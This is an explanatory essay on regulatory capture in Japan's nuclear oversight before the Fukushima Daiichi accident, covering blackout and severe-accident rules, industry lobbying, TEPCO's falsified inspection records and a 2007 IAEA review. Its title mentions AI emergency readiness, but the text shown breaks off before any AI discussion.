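# Regulatory capture of nuclear safety oversight before the Fukushima Daiichi accident, and its lessons for verifying AI emergency readiness

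## Who regulated Japan's reactors, and what regulatory capture means

The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear accident began on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off the electricity that cooled the reactors at a power station on Japan's Pacific coast. Sixteen months later, an independent commission of Japan's parliament, the National Diet, concluded in *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (2012) that the disaster was "manmade". The commission (NAIIC) blamed collusion between the government, the regulators and the station's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO). It called the regulators' relationship with the electricity companies a typical example of "regulatory capture", in which a regulator comes to serve the interests of the industry it oversees instead of the public's.

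### A plant without power

A nuclear reactor keeps producing heat after it is shut down. Control rods end the chain reaction within seconds, but the radioactive fragments of split uranium atoms keep decaying in the fuel. This decay heat starts at 6 or 7 per cent of the reactor's full output and is still above 1 per cent an hour later. Unless more water is supplied to carry the heat away, the water around the fuel boils off, the fuel overheats and melts, and its metal casing reacts with steam to release hydrogen, which can explode. The pumps that supply the water, the valves that lower the pressure and the gauges that show how much water is left need electricity. Some back-up cooling systems at Fukushima Daiichi ran on the reactor's own steam, but their controls needed batteries.

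Three of the plant's six reactors were running when the earthquake struck at 14:46, and all three shut down automatically. The shaking damaged transmission equipment and cut the plant off from the grid, and emergency diesel generators started. About fifty minutes later the tsunami flooded the site. The water reached about 14 metres above sea level, and the main buildings stood at about 10 metres. Only Unit 6 still had a working generator. The other five units were in station blackout, the loss of all alternating-current power from the grid and from a plant's own generators. Units 1, 2 and 4 also lost their batteries, which left operators in dark control rooms without readings. Unit 3's batteries gave out before dawn on 13 March.

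The fuel in Unit 1 was overheating by the first evening. Unit 3 followed on 13 March and Unit 2 on 14 March. Hydrogen explosions wrecked three reactor buildings, and about 150,000 people had to leave their homes. NAIIC left open whether the earthquake had already damaged safety equipment at Unit 1 before the tsunami arrived.

### The companies, the ministry and the regulators

TEPCO was one of ten privately owned utilities that each supplied electricity to a region of Japan. Their joint body, the Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC), was founded in 1952. It had no official role in nuclear safety and no regulator supervised it, but NAIIC identified it as the main channel through which the utilities resisted new requirements, both with regulators and among academic experts.

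Japan had pushed nuclear power hard since the oil shocks of the 1970s to secure its energy supply, and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) continued that policy. METI also contained the regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which was created in the government reorganisation of January 2001. Before then, METI's predecessor had regulated the country's power reactors itself. NISA inspected plants, told operators to reassess them when standards changed, and was supposed to take the lead in a nuclear emergency. NAIIC judged that NISA lacked the expertise for this work.

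The Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC) was outside METI and, from 2001, was part of the Cabinet Office. It was older than NISA, having split off in 1978 from the commission in charge of atomic energy policy. The prime minister appointed its members with the Diet's approval. The NSC wrote the guidelines that defined a safe design and carried out a second review of the regulator's work. It could send recommendations to government agencies in the prime minister's name, but it did not give orders to power companies.

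Earthquake safety shows how the regulators and the companies divided the work. In 2006 the NSC revised its guideline on earthquake-resistant design. NISA then told TEPCO and the other operators to reassess their own existing plants against the new guideline, a process called a backcheck. Before 2011 backchecks were not legally binding, so how fast they went, and whether any reinforcement followed, depended on the companies' willingness and on how hard NISA chose to press them.

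Formally, NISA checked the companies and the NSC checked NISA. The obvious weakness was that NISA belonged to METI, a ministry whose policy depended on the reactors running. NAIIC called the regulators' independence from politicians, the promoting ministries and the operators "a mockery", but dependence on each of these is a different problem. A ministry can pressure its own safety agency for reasons of energy policy without any company asking it to. NAIIC even described TEPCO as obeying and relying on METI, which is hard to reconcile with a simple picture of a company controlling its regulators.

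### Three accounts of capture

Regulatory capture is a serious charge, but NAIIC used the term rather loosely. In one passage it means that oversight of an industry effectively ceases. In another, capture results from the regulators' lack of expertise, and in a third, from a "social structure" that lets people justify what they do and leave no records. Each use has a counterpart in the academic literature, where the explanations and remedies differ.

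The economic account comes from George Stigler of the University of Chicago, whose paper *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) treats regulation as a product with a supply and a demand. Only the state has the power to coerce, and an industry that can steer this power can use it to obtain subsidies, keep out new competitors, hold back substitutes for its product or fix prices. Politicians supply these benefits in return for votes and money. The industry usually prevails over the public because its members are few and each has a lot at stake, while an ordinary voter loses so little from any one rule that learning about it is hardly worth the trouble. Stigler concluded that regulation usually works mainly for the benefit of the regulated industry.

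Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, note that Stigler's article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", although scholars now cite it almost automatically when they discuss the subject. They also find its evidence thin. One of Stigler's tests concerned the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the 1930s. States where railway freight travelled only short distances had stricter limits, and Stigler took this as a sign of railway influence, since trucks competed with trains mainly on short routes. But thinly populated states tend to have longer freight hauls and emptier roads, on which heavy trucks do less harm. Regulators who cared only about the public could have produced the same pattern, so the fact that an industry gains from a rule does not show that it obtained the rule.

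Nuclear safety fits Stigler's account awkwardly in another way. The industries Stigler described wanted regulation because it protected them from competitors, whereas Japan's utilities are accused of keeping regulation weak. In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) call this "corrosive capture", in which organised firms make the rules, or their enforcement, less strict than the law intended or the public interest would recommend. Stigler's reasoning about incentives still applies reasonably well. One company bears the cost of reinforcing a plant, or of closing it for months during the work, at a known date. The benefit is a small reduction in the yearly chance of a disaster, spread over a great many people, most of whom will never hear that the work was discussed.

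A second account explains capture by culture rather than by bribes and favours. In *Cultural Capture and the Financial Crisis*, Kwak (2014) argues that American bank regulators often took the banks' side before 2007 because of "cultural capture", influence that works through shared and mostly unspoken assumptions. Many of these regulators seem to have sincerely believed that deregulation was good for the country. Regulators accept a view more readily when it comes from people they see as their own kind, people of higher status, or people they know socially. Much of the evidence comes from laboratory experiments. In one, participants whom the organisers had labelled "stars" after a trivia quiz received better offers in a bargaining game, although the labels were in effect random. Kwak also gives an anecdote from 2010, when staff of a planned consumer protection bureau visited a large financial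 institution. A company executive introduced himself to a stranger he took for one of the visitors. The stranger replied, "No, I'm one of you", but in fact worked for the agency that regulated the bank.

Experiments of this kind show that such biases exist, but not how much of any actual decision they explain. Kwak concedes that in most cases nobody will be able to prove that cultural capture decided the outcome, since people always have several reasons for believing what they believe. Kwak's idea is about what happens when regulators and the people they regulate share careers and a circle of acquaintances, and the examples are American. It is easily confused with a claim that NAIIC's chairman, Kiyoshi Kurokawa, made in the preface to the English summary, which traces the disaster to habits of Japanese culture such as reflexive obedience and reluctance to question authority.

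The third account attributes capture to the regulator's dependence on industry for knowledge. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* (McCarty, 2017) models a legislature deciding whether to give an agency power over a firm when only the firm understands what different policies would do. Officials find it very hard to build their own expertise in such a complex field. They learn by monitoring how the firm regulates itself, so they depend heavily on its willingness to do so. The legal scholar Nicholas Bagley, whom Kwak cites, adds that an agency acting in good faith can end up in this position if it lacks the means to question what the industry tells it. Nuclear power looks like a clear case, since the operator runs the plant and holds its records. Even the operator's records may be poor, however. NAIIC found that TEPCO did not have proper piping diagrams for Fukushima Daiichi.

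It matters which account is right, because a remedy for one may do nothing for another. Restrictions on gifts and on later jobs in the industry address self-interest. They do not help an agency whose engineers cannot check a company's calculations, and they may make matters worse if the only people able to check them have worked for the company.

### What it takes to prove capture

All this makes capture easy to suspect, but Carpenter and Moss complain that scholars and commentators have too often stopped at suspicion. They compare it to a murder case in which neighbours heard a father and son quarrelling bitterly a few days before the father was killed. The police have good reason to look at the son, but nobody should convict him on the quarrel alone. Their historical example is an 1892 letter in which Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, assured a railway president that the new federal railway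 commission would come to share the railways' views. Writers have cited the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission, but it shows only that one interested observer expected them to.

Their own definition is narrower than NAIIC's. Capture occurs when regulation turns away from the public interest and towards the industry's, consistently or repeatedly, because the industry intended this and acted to bring it about. The turn may be in the text of the rules or in their application. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore show three things:

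1. what the public interest required, stated in a form that evidence or argument could overturn;
2. that policy moved away from this and towards what the industry wanted;
3. that the industry acted with the aim of moving it, and with enough effect to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Hindsight can distort the first of these judgments. Bad outcomes do not prove bad policy, as Kwak says of the financial crisis, because a sensible decision can still turn out badly. A policy should be judged by what people could have known at the time. The height of the wave on 11 March 2011 therefore does not by itself prove that Japan's regulators had made bad policy. That judgment depends on what information they had about tsunamis and power failures before that day, and what a regulator concerned only with safety would have done with it.

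The second requirement is harder to apply to corrosive capture than to Stigler's kind, because corrosive capture may produce no new rule. The shift can consist of a draft that was never adopted or a deadline that was postponed, so a critic has to say what should have happened and by when.

Carpenter and Moss are strict about the third. Showing that an industry had a motive or benefited is not enough, since a rule can end up favouring an industry through error, coincidence or slow bureaucratic drift. They admit that this standard may cause them to miss real cases, but they accept this because they think false diagnoses are currently the more common mistake. By their own account, even the closest American case, the old Civil Aeronautics Board's protection of established airlines, falls short on this point. Under their definition, a regulator that goes wrong merely because it does not understand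 the technology is not captured, nor is one that has absorbed the industry's outlook without any company having set out to achieve this. Both failures can still be as dangerous as capture for people who live near the plant.

Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefit of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off with no regulation of the activity, or with a new policy and a new agency. Japan replaced both NISA and the NSC with a new agency, the Nuclear Regulation Authority (NRA), in September 2012, but this is not evidence of strong capture, or of any capture.

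The third requirement is the hardest to establish in the Japanese case. The National Diet of Japan's NAIIC report describes regulators and operators as having a mutual interest in avoiding shutdowns and lawsuits, because both had told the public for years that the plants were safe. A regulator in that position might go easy on the companies for its own reasons, even without lobbying. The fact that delay suited TEPCO therefore proves little. Records of what the companies asked for, and of what the regulators did next, are much stronger evidence.

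## 1991 to 2010: How planning for a total loss of power was left to the operators

In August 1990, the NSC issued a design guideline that was still unchanged when the tsunami reached Fukushima Daiichi. Guideline 27, its article on power supplies, required a plant to shut down safely and keep its reactor cool during a "short-term" station blackout, the loss of all alternating current. Under an accompanying note, "no particular considerations are necessary" against a long-term loss, in the official English wording reproduced by The Japan Times' *Long term power loss not foreseen in nuclear guidelines* (2011). The note's reason was that repairs to the transmission lines or the emergency supply could be expected. Miyasaka (2021), in *Why was Introduction of Station Blackout Regulation Late?*, adds that the same note let designers disregard a total loss of power altogether if the emergency supply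 was reliable enough, for instance because it ran all the time.

The guideline did not define "short-term". Reviewers had taken it since 1977 to mean thirty minutes, and in practice they checked that the plant had a cooling system that could work through a blackout of that length and batteries that could run its controls. In 2011 the NSC could only infer that the figure came from a very rough estimate made in September 1976, which combined the frequency of transmission failures with the chance that a diesel generator would not start. People asked about the figure repeatedly during safety reviews, but the NSC did not revise it. One of those involved later told investigators that the rule had never seemed suspicious, partly because senior colleagues with deep expertise had written it.

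### Why a long blackout looked negligible

The reasoning had some basis, since Japan's grid was reliable and its emergency generators usually started. Its weakness was assuming that the grid and the generators would fail independently.

Suppose a plant loses grid power for many hours once in a hundred years, and each of its two emergency generators fails one time in a hundred. If these failures are independent, the chance of losing all power in a given year is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. A third generator would reduce it to one in a hundred million.

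Now add a flood that comes once in ten thousand years, drowns every generator and coincides with the loss of the grid, as a tsunami might if the earthquake behind it has already cut the power lines. The yearly chance of a blackout becomes 0.000001 + 0.0001, or about one in ten thousand. That is a hundred times the earlier figure, and almost all of it comes from the flood. In general:

yearly chance of blackout ≈ (g × dⁿ) + (f × q)

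Here g is the yearly chance of losing the grid, d the chance that one generator fails, n the number of generators, f the yearly chance of the flood, and q the chance that such a flood disables everything. Adding generators in the same basement shrinks only the first term of the sum. Even if only one such flood in ten disabled the whole supply, floods would cause ten times as many blackouts as all independent failures combined. Engineers call the loss of several generators to a single event a common-cause failure.

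TEPCO later estimated, in a risk assessment for Fukushima Daiichi, that the yearly chance of a tsunami above the design height was roughly one in ten thousand, according to *Items to be Considered in Terms of Prevention of Accidents* by the government's Investigation Committee (2012), whose inquiry was separate from NAIIC's. TEPCO concluded that the risk was not high. But Japanese estimates that counted only faults inside the plant gave a far smaller chance that a blackout would damage the core of a typical boiling-water reactor, the type at Fukushima Daiichi: between about two in a hundred million and two in ten million a year. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a target for existing reactors of no more than one case of core damage in ten thousand years from all causes combined. If every tsunami above the design height led to core damage, the risk from tsunamis alone would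 have been about equal to that limit.

France had a near miss of this kind in December 1999. As Miyasaka recounts, all four reactors at the Blayais plant lost one of their outside power supplies during a storm, and two lost their main lines too and had to rely on diesel generators. The wind and incoming tide pushed the Gironde over the plant's flood wall, and the water disabled pumps and electrical equipment at two units. The cores stayed cool, and the French utility afterwards planned for a blackout of three days instead of one. Miyasaka complains that Japanese nuclear journals and reports rarely mentioned such events.

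### The American rule and the "composition"

The United States had meanwhile introduced a regulation on blackouts. Its plants had lost outside power fairly often, and their diesel generators had sometimes failed to start, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took up the problem in 1980. In 1988 it adopted a rule that required every plant to cope with a blackout for a specified time, which depended on the number and reliability of the plant's generators, how often it was likely to lose grid power and how long restoring that power would take. The Investigation Committee lists the possible times as two, four, six or eight hours, which may be an error for two, four, eight or sixteen.

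TEPCO had looked into the American approach well before the NSC did. In 1985, the NRC published a draft that would have required plants to withstand a total loss of power for four hours. TEPCO and the manufacturers Toshiba and Hitachi then found that typical Japanese boiling-water reactors could manage about eight. In August 1990, the month the NSC issued its guideline, TEPCO added a blackout procedure to its emergency manuals for Fukushima Daiichi. The procedure assumed that the batteries would last eight hours.

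In 1991 the NSC set up a working group on blackouts with five expert members. Staff from TEPCO, Kansai Electric Power and the state's atomic energy research institute also took part. In October 1992 the commission's secretariat, then part of the Science and Technology Agency, sent the utilities a questionnaire. The Japan Times' *Watchdog let utilities justify omitting nuclear plant power supply safety steps* (2012) reports that the secretariat told them to "write a composition" on why nobody needed to consider blackouts longer than thirty minutes.

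Their replies differed. Kansai Electric called the risk extremely low, but according to the Investigation Committee it also wrote that it could not firmly establish a basis for the thirty-minute design requirement. TEPCO answered that the position was acceptable as long as nobody reduced the existing safety margins. It cited reliable power supplies and plants that could withstand at least five hours without power, rather than the required thirty minutes. The guideline did not change after the working group reported in June 1993. The group's report contained a passage very similar to TEPCO's answer. The power companies had also drafted the report's sections on plant design, operation and countermeasures, while the secretariat wrote the conclusion.

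NAIIC treats what is evidently the same episode as proof of collusion, and says it had to use its legal powers to obtain the evidence. Its English summary attributes the request to NISA, which did not exist until 2001. The Investigation Committee is more cautious. It thinks the experts may have made their own assessment and used TEPCO's answer as reference material, because the final text was not a copy of that answer. It still calls the request inappropriate for a regulator. Haruki Madarame, who chaired the NSC at the time of the accident, apologised for the power companies' part in the drafting.

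The secretariat had apparently decided to exclude the long blackout before it sent the companies the questionnaire, which asked them for arguments to support that decision. This is damaging because it suggests that the regulator relied on industry for its reasoning, but the questionnaire does not record any lobbying or show who first wanted the exclusion.

Miyasaka notes that the 1993 report acknowledged the American and French rules on long blackouts. It also recommended operator training, a separate risk assessment for each plant, and the use of new findings in design and operation. Miyasaka complains that everyone then forgot this advice.

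Copying the American rule would probably not have prevented the accident at Fukushima Daiichi. The NRC had considered snow, hurricanes and tornadoes as causes of a blackout, but not earthquakes or floods, and Japan's plants could already withstand a blackout for longer than the four hours the rule would have required. In March 2011 the blackout lasted for days, and flooding also disabled the batteries at three units. The working group's more serious omission was that it never discussed blackouts caused by anything outside the plant, even the bad weather that the NRC had considered.

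### Severe accidents become a voluntary matter

Severe accidents, which go beyond what a plant's designers allowed for and damage the reactor core, had become an international concern after Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986. An NSC panel began to study them in 1987 and later proposed, in a passage that NAIIC quotes, to leave measures for dealing with them to the operators' "technical competency" and "expertise". In May 1992 the commission decided to strongly encourage operators to prepare their own measures, such as extra ways to inject water or release pressure, but not to require them. It reasoned that severe accidents were so improbable that, from an engineering point of view, they could not really happen.

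Officials told investigators that they had not made the measures mandatory because a new legal requirement would have implied that the existing rules were inadequate and the plants defective. The government had defended reactor licences in court against opponents of nuclear power by arguing that those rules made the plants safe enough. A former ministry official said that even when policymakers saw something better abroad, they could not get past Japan's earlier judgments. The voluntary programme was at least a step forward from what some people had wanted. They had argued that no measures were needed because the calculated risk was already below the IAEA's target.

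It covered only faults that began inside the plant, such as a burst pipe, a failed pump or an operator's mistake. The main reason was that in 1992 Japan had a workable method of probabilistic safety assessment only for internal faults at a running reactor. In such an assessment, engineers list the sequences of failures that could damage the core and estimate how likely each one is. In December 1990, however, the NRC had published a study of five American plants that analysed earthquakes in detail at two of them. At one, Surry in Virginia, a sufficiently violent earthquake could cause a common-cause blackout by tearing both the emergency power equipment and the diesel generators from their mountings. A Japanese working group discussed the study. Its chairman, Shunsuke Kondo of the University of Tokyo, told the Investigation Committee that the group had expected measures for internal faults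 to work after an earthquake too, provided that the plant did not go over a "cliff-edge".

The industry also had a say in the wording. Officials testified that a first draft of the ministry's July 1992 request to the utilities would have called for pressure vents whatever the risk assessments showed, and for research on earthquakes and other outside causes. They then adjusted the text with the companies, with public acceptance in mind. TEPCO staff confirmed that they had arranged for the request not to mention earthquakes explicitly, because the method was immature and nobody could tell which equipment would still work after a shock strong enough to break the emergency cooling. These are real technical difficulties, but this testimony comes closer to showing capture than the questionnaire does, because a company sought a change in a regulator's text for its own reasons and obtained it.

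No rule required the equipment added under the programme to withstand earthquakes, and NAIIC found that it was weaker than the ordinary safety equipment it was supposed to back up.

The excuse that the methods were immature became weaker over time. Kondo, who later chaired the NSC's committee on safety goals, agreed that by the early 2000s engineers could have used earthquake assessments to plan for severe accidents. He had intended to introduce them in the second round of each plant's ten-yearly safety reviews. NISA instead weakened the link between those reviews and severe accidents. When it made the reviews compulsory in 2003, after a scandal over falsified inspection records, it left the risk assessments voluntary and stopped collecting them for experts to examine. An official admitted to the Investigation Committee that this had been a worry at the time. Kondo attributed these decisions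 to the scandal, which he said had completely absorbed the agency.

Japanese officials also knew that planning for severe accidents was advancing abroad. In March 2007 a panel that included NISA and the NSC prepared comments on a draft IAEA guide to severe accidents. One of its papers noted that the guide covered fires, earthquakes and floods, whereas Japan considered only internal faults in running reactors. The comments Japan then sent to the IAEA did not mention this difference. In October 2008 the NSC invited outside experts to discuss a new reactor at Tomari, in Hokkaido, and they recommended planning for large earthquakes and other external events. The group met only once. Atsuyuki Suzuki, who then chaired the NSC, later said that the commission had been busy with the earthquake backchecks, and that seriously trying to deal with severe accidents would have become a "monumental task"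 and got out of control.

### B.5.b

The United States took a different approach to the problem after the attacks of 11 September 2001. On 25 February 2002 the NRC issued a confidential security order to its plants. Section B.5.b covered the loss of a large part of a plant to explosion or fire, such as from an airliner crash. Operators had to prepare equipment and staff, then ways to keep the spent fuel pool cool, and finally ways to cool the core and protect the containment around it. They relied heavily on portable equipment such as diesel-driven pumps, hoses and small power supplies, stored where the same event was unlikely to destroy them. Under this approach, operators start from the damage and plan how to keep the fuel cool, so their plans do not depend on an estimate of how likely the cause is.

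NISA learned of the American work in stages. The Investigation Committee records that NISA's deputy director-general, Shin Aoyama, visited the NRC in March 2006, and that in January 2007 the agency received the material shown at that meeting. A second delegation went in May 2008. One of its members remembered that the Americans had offered a briefing on condition that the visitors did not take notes or record it. NISA then asked for the text of B.5.b, and the NRC refused.

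Secrecy therefore explains only part of what followed. The NRC published a draft regulation with similar requirements in September 2007 and the final version in March 2009, so anyone could read about their purpose two years before the accident. NISA treated the matter as one of aircraft crashes, and worked with its technical support body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, to study the effects of a crash on a nuclear plant. In June 2010 it decided that plants need not be designed for an accidental crash, because the yearly chance was below one in ten million. In January 2011 it adopted a plan to move step by step towards rules on aircraft impact, and was arranging another meeting with the NRC when the tsunami struck.

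Its officials said progress was slow because they had first wanted a system for sharing secrets with the power companies, considered terrorism less likely in Japan than in the United States, and were short of staff. The official in charge of severe accidents at NISA added that the approach since 1992 had been to use whatever was already on the site. He had not thought of bringing in equipment from outside until he watched the first two days of the accident.

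NAIIC listed the failure to pass B.5.b on to TEPCO among the regulators' faults, and thought the measures might have prevented the accident if TEPCO had adopted them. Kondo, who by then headed the commission responsible for nuclear security policy, said nobody had told him either, and that NISA should at least have discussed the information with its own safety staff. There is no sign that a power company asked NISA to withhold it. The failure seems to have come from the government's priorities and from poor information sharing within it, and it was not capture by Carpenter and Moss's strict definition.

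### The federation's lobbying in 2010

NISA began to reconsider the voluntary system in December 2009, when it set up an internal review with its technical support body. In February 2010 it endorsed a report that recommended studying legal requirements for severe accidents, because several countries were preparing them for new reactor designs. By April the review had produced an interim report that discussed how strict Japanese rules should be. It also covered backfitting, the legal duty to bring existing plants up to a newer standard.

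This threatened the power companies much more than a rule for new plants would have, because nearly all their money was in reactors already running. According to NAIIC, they lobbied the regulators aggressively through FEPC to slow the process down, because they wanted to avoid backfits that would interrupt the operation of existing reactors and to reduce the risk of lawsuits. Opponents could have used a new requirement to argue that plants without the equipment were unsafe. The Investigation Committee describes the contacts much more mildly, saying only that NISA "exchanged opinions" with the NSC and FEPC and held hearings with manufacturers.

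The regulators had shared the fear of lawsuits since 1992, and they also worried about the towns around the plants. Nobuaki Terasaka, NISA's director-general, told the Investigation Committee that if anyone asked whether a plant was safe, the agency answered that of course it was. Even supporters of nuclear power objected when officials tried to explain the remaining risk, because their explanations seemed to contradict earlier assurances. NISA thus had its own reasons to go slowly, regardless of what FEPC asked for.

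FEPC's intention is clear enough from NAIIC's account, but the effect of its lobbying is hard to measure. NISA kept working on severe-accident rules and had planned a public discussion of them for 18 March 2011, an interim report for later that year and the technical details for the summer of 2012. The lobbying may have lengthened this timetable, but NISA had begun its review only fifteen months before the accident, so even a quick decision would have left the companies little time to buy and install equipment.

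## 1999 to 2010: The safety agency, its inspections and its emergency drills

Before 2011, Japan had a system for checking that nuclear companies followed the rules and that the towns around their plants could cope with an emergency. That system goes back to an accident at a small fuel factory in Tokaimura, a village about 110 kilometres from Tokyo.

### The accident at Tokaimura

On 30 September 1999, three workers at a factory owned by JCO, a subsidiary of Sumitomo Metal Mining, were preparing uranium fuel for an experimental reactor. The approved process sent the uranium solution through a tall, narrow tank, which lets too many neutrons escape for a chain reaction to keep going. To save time, the workers mixed the solution in steel buckets and poured it by hand into a much wider tank. The seventh bucket brought the uranium in the tank to about 16 kilograms, almost seven times the limit,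 and a chain reaction began. It lasted about 20 hours, until other workers drained the water from a cooling jacket that had been reflecting neutrons back into the tank. Two of the three men died of radiation injuries.

The factory had no alarm for a chain reaction because the licensing authorities had concluded that such a reaction could not happen there. The national plan for nuclear disasters did not cover the site, apparently for the same reason. After the accident, it took five hours for 161 people who lived within 350 metres to begin leaving, and twelve hours for officials to tell about 300,000 people to stay indoors.

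The Science and Technology Agency, which regulated the factory, did not routinely check how JCO made its fuel. JCO's manual had allowed the buckets since 1996, and the company had never submitted this change for approval because it expected a refusal. An inspector could easily have found the problem at any time by comparing the manual with the licence. Watching the work would have been less reliable, since JCO seldom made this kind of fuel and the batch was its first for the experimental reactor in three years.

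A law on nuclear emergencies followed on 17 December 1999. Its current English version, Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Special Measures for Responding to Nuclear Disasters* (1999), has one chapter on operators' duties to prevent disasters and another on declaring an emergency. Article 10 requires an operator to notify the authorities of certain serious events. If the conditions in Article 15 are met, the prime minister declares an emergency and heads a national response headquarters. The law also led to regular drills and a local command post near each plant, called an off-site centre. NISA's leading role in an emergency came from this law.

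### An agency staffed by its ministry

NISA was part of METI and was attached to the Agency for Natural Resources and Energy, which promoted nuclear power. It drew its managers from the ministry's career officials, who usually changed posts every two or three years. Terasaka, its director-general in March 2011, was an economics graduate whose previous post had been in commerce and retail policy. In 2004, the head of the energy agency's nuclear planning division told a subordinate to conceal estimates that disposing of spent fuel directly would cost a quarter to a third as much as reprocessing it, as government policy required. The division head became the ministry's counsellor for the reform of nuclear safety regulation in 2011.

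Officials in such a career have little time to learn a technical field, and they know that their next job may be to promote the industry they now inspect. The no-return rule was a later attempt to address the second problem. NISA sometimes did promotional work itself. In 2011, two power companies, Chubu Electric and Shikoku Electric, disclosed that NISA had asked them to arrange sympathetic audiences and questions for public symposiums on nuclear power. Here the regulator was recruiting the companies to support a government policy, whereas in capture the companies influence the regulator.

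The other link was that Japanese officials often retired into well-paid posts in the companies their ministry dealt with, a practice known as amakudari, or "descent from heaven". METI counted 68 of its former officials who had joined twelve power companies over about fifty years. Toru Ishida left his post as head of the energy agency in August 2010 and became an adviser to TEPCO in January 2011.

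Sixty-eight people in fifty years is fewer than one and a half a year across all the companies, which is not many for a ministry of METI's size. The count also doesn't show how any of them had treated TEPCO while in office. Amakudari may still have mattered, because a few desirable jobs can influence many people who hope to get one. Its influence was probably stronger on senior officials than on the engineers who visited plants.

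The nuclear industry also gave money to academics who advised the regulators. After the accident, newspaper reporters found that 24 of the NSC's 89 commissioners and outside reviewers had received about 85 million yen in donations from nuclear companies and industry bodies over five years. Each recipient got an average of roughly 700,000 yen a year, a useful but modest addition to a laboratory's budget. The donations were legal, and no one has tied a particular decision to any of them. But they would have given an outsider good reason to ask who else had checked a reviewer's conclusions.

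The Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization (JNES), NISA's technical support body, carried out many of NISA's inspections and relied on the companies to do so. It inspected fuel made by Global Nuclear Fuel Japan using a manual that it had copied almost entirely from the manufacturer's draft, including the layout. The draft gave the wrong minimum length for the fuel rods, three to five centimetres shorter than the figure JNES had already reported to the government, but JNES's examiners used the manual without noticing. JNES later found that it had made the same mistake in three earlier inspections of the company's fuel.

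When a newspaper asked about this, the deputy head of inspections, Masaharu Kudo, first replied that JNES checked the company's data and produced its own manual. The newspaper then obtained both documents through information requests and found them identical. Kudo then said that JNES could write manuals independently, but "we'd be at it all day". McCarty's model of regulation describes this dependence on industry knowledge, which required no lobbying here. Comparing the two documents would have shown that the inspection could not catch an error in the manufacturer's figures.

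### The falsified inspection records

In July 2000 Kei Sugaoka, an engineer who had worked for General Electric, wrote to the ministry about cracks he had found in the steam dryer of Unit 1 during a 1989 inspection at Fukushima Daiichi. The steam dryer sits above the core and removes water droplets from the steam. According to Sugaoka, TEPCO had footage of the cracks cut from the inspection video.

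The officials who received Sugaoka's report, and who became part of NISA the following January, asked TEPCO to check its reactors instead of sending their own investigators. They also gave the company material that identified him. The Diet had added protection for whistle-blowers to the reactor law after Tokaimura, so this was a serious breach. It was also a foolish way to run an inquiry, because it showed TEPCO what to prepare for and showed other potential whistle-blowers that they might be exposed too.

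The reactors kept running for two more years. The inquiry made little progress until General Electric began to cooperate and supplied its own records. NISA made the affair public on 29 August 2002. TEPCO admitted to falsifying reports to the regulators in 29 cases between 1988 and 1998, according to Science 2.0, a science blog. Some of the hidden cracks were in core shrouds, the steel cylinders that surround the fuel, and were more serious than those Sugaoka had reported. TEPCO's chairman and president resigned.

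That autumn, it also emerged that workers had secretly pumped air into Unit 1's containment during a statutory leak test to hide how much was escaping. NISA ordered the unit to stay shut for a year. By the middle of April 2003, all 17 of TEPCO's reactors were out of service for inspections and repairs, and the company was warning of power shortages in Tokyo that summer. NISA therefore had the power to keep reactors closed, and used it once the deception was public.

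The rules gave operators one reason to hide cracks. Japan had no standard for how much cracking was acceptable in a reactor already in use, so an operator who reported even a harmless crack risked a long shutdown. Reforms that took effect in October 2003 introduced such a standard, gave legal force to inspections that companies had previously carried out on their own authority, increased penalties and created JNES. NISA also set up a committee to handle reports from whistle-blowers. These changes were sensible, but they still depended on operators keeping honest records.

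The search for old deceptions had also been incomplete. In March 2007, after METI ordered all the power companies to review their records, Hokuriku Electric disclosed that control rods had slipped out of its Shika reactor during maintenance in June 1999 and started a chain reaction. This happened three months before Tokaimura, and the company hid it for almost eight years. TEPCO then disclosed a similar event at Fukushima Daiichi in 1978.

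A better inspector could have caught some of this earlier. The contractors who did the work had their own reports, videos and staff, and comparing their evidence with TEPCO's records would have exposed the cracks missing from those records. The faked leak test was harder to detect, because workers had staged an official test to deceive whoever relied on the result. An inspector would have needed to control the equipment and check every line into the containment.

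### What the IAEA's reviewers found in 2007

Three months after the new disclosures, foreign regulators examined NISA. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007) records a visit from 25 to 30 June by ten experts from nine countries, led by André-Claude Lacoste, the head of France's nuclear safety authority. They found NISA "effectively independent" of the energy agency, as the IAEA required, and suggested that the law could make this clearer. Five years later, NAIIC called this independence a mockery.

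The method explains some of this difference. Before the visit, NISA assessed itself and supplied a package of documents. During the week, the reviewers interviewed officials, met the energy agency and industry representatives, and watched one inspection. On independence, they noted that the law required METI's minister to put safety ahead of promotion if the two conflicted. That requirement establishes the minister's legal duty, but doesn't show what officials did when such conflicts arose. The IAEA acknowledged these limits, describing the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" but a way for regulators to learn from one another.

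Several of the team's recommendations now look more perceptive than its verdict on independence. The team wanted NISA to plan its future staffing and pay more attention to human and organisational causes of accidents. It also asked for a clearer division of work between NISA and the NSC, and for relations with industry that were "frank and open yet formal". It praised NISA for investigating major events thoroughly and making the companies take countermeasures. This praise was generous, given that NISA had taken two years to act on Sugaoka's letter and had only just learned of two hidden chain reactions.

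The reviewers could have asked for the file on that letter, or for a list of the jobs NISA's senior staff had held before and after working there. Either would have been a better test of NISA's independence than the text of the law. But a peer review requires an invitation from the host, and a host that expects an investigation may not invite reviewers.

NISA had asked for a review of nuclear power plant safety, and the team did not examine emergency preparedness, for which the IAEA offered a separate service. Sixteen days after the visit ended, a strong earthquake struck off Niigata and caused a fire at Kashiwazaki-Kariwa, the TEPCO plant the team had visited.

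### The argument over evacuation zones

Government officials had disagreed about emergency planning the year before. The IAEA was preparing guidance under which people within about 3 to 5 kilometres of a badly damaged reactor would leave at once, before any radioactive release, and the authorities would plan urgent protective measures up to 30 kilometres away. Japan planned for only 8 to 10 kilometres and had no inner zone for immediate evacuation. In 2006 the NSC began to revise its guidelines to fit the international approach.

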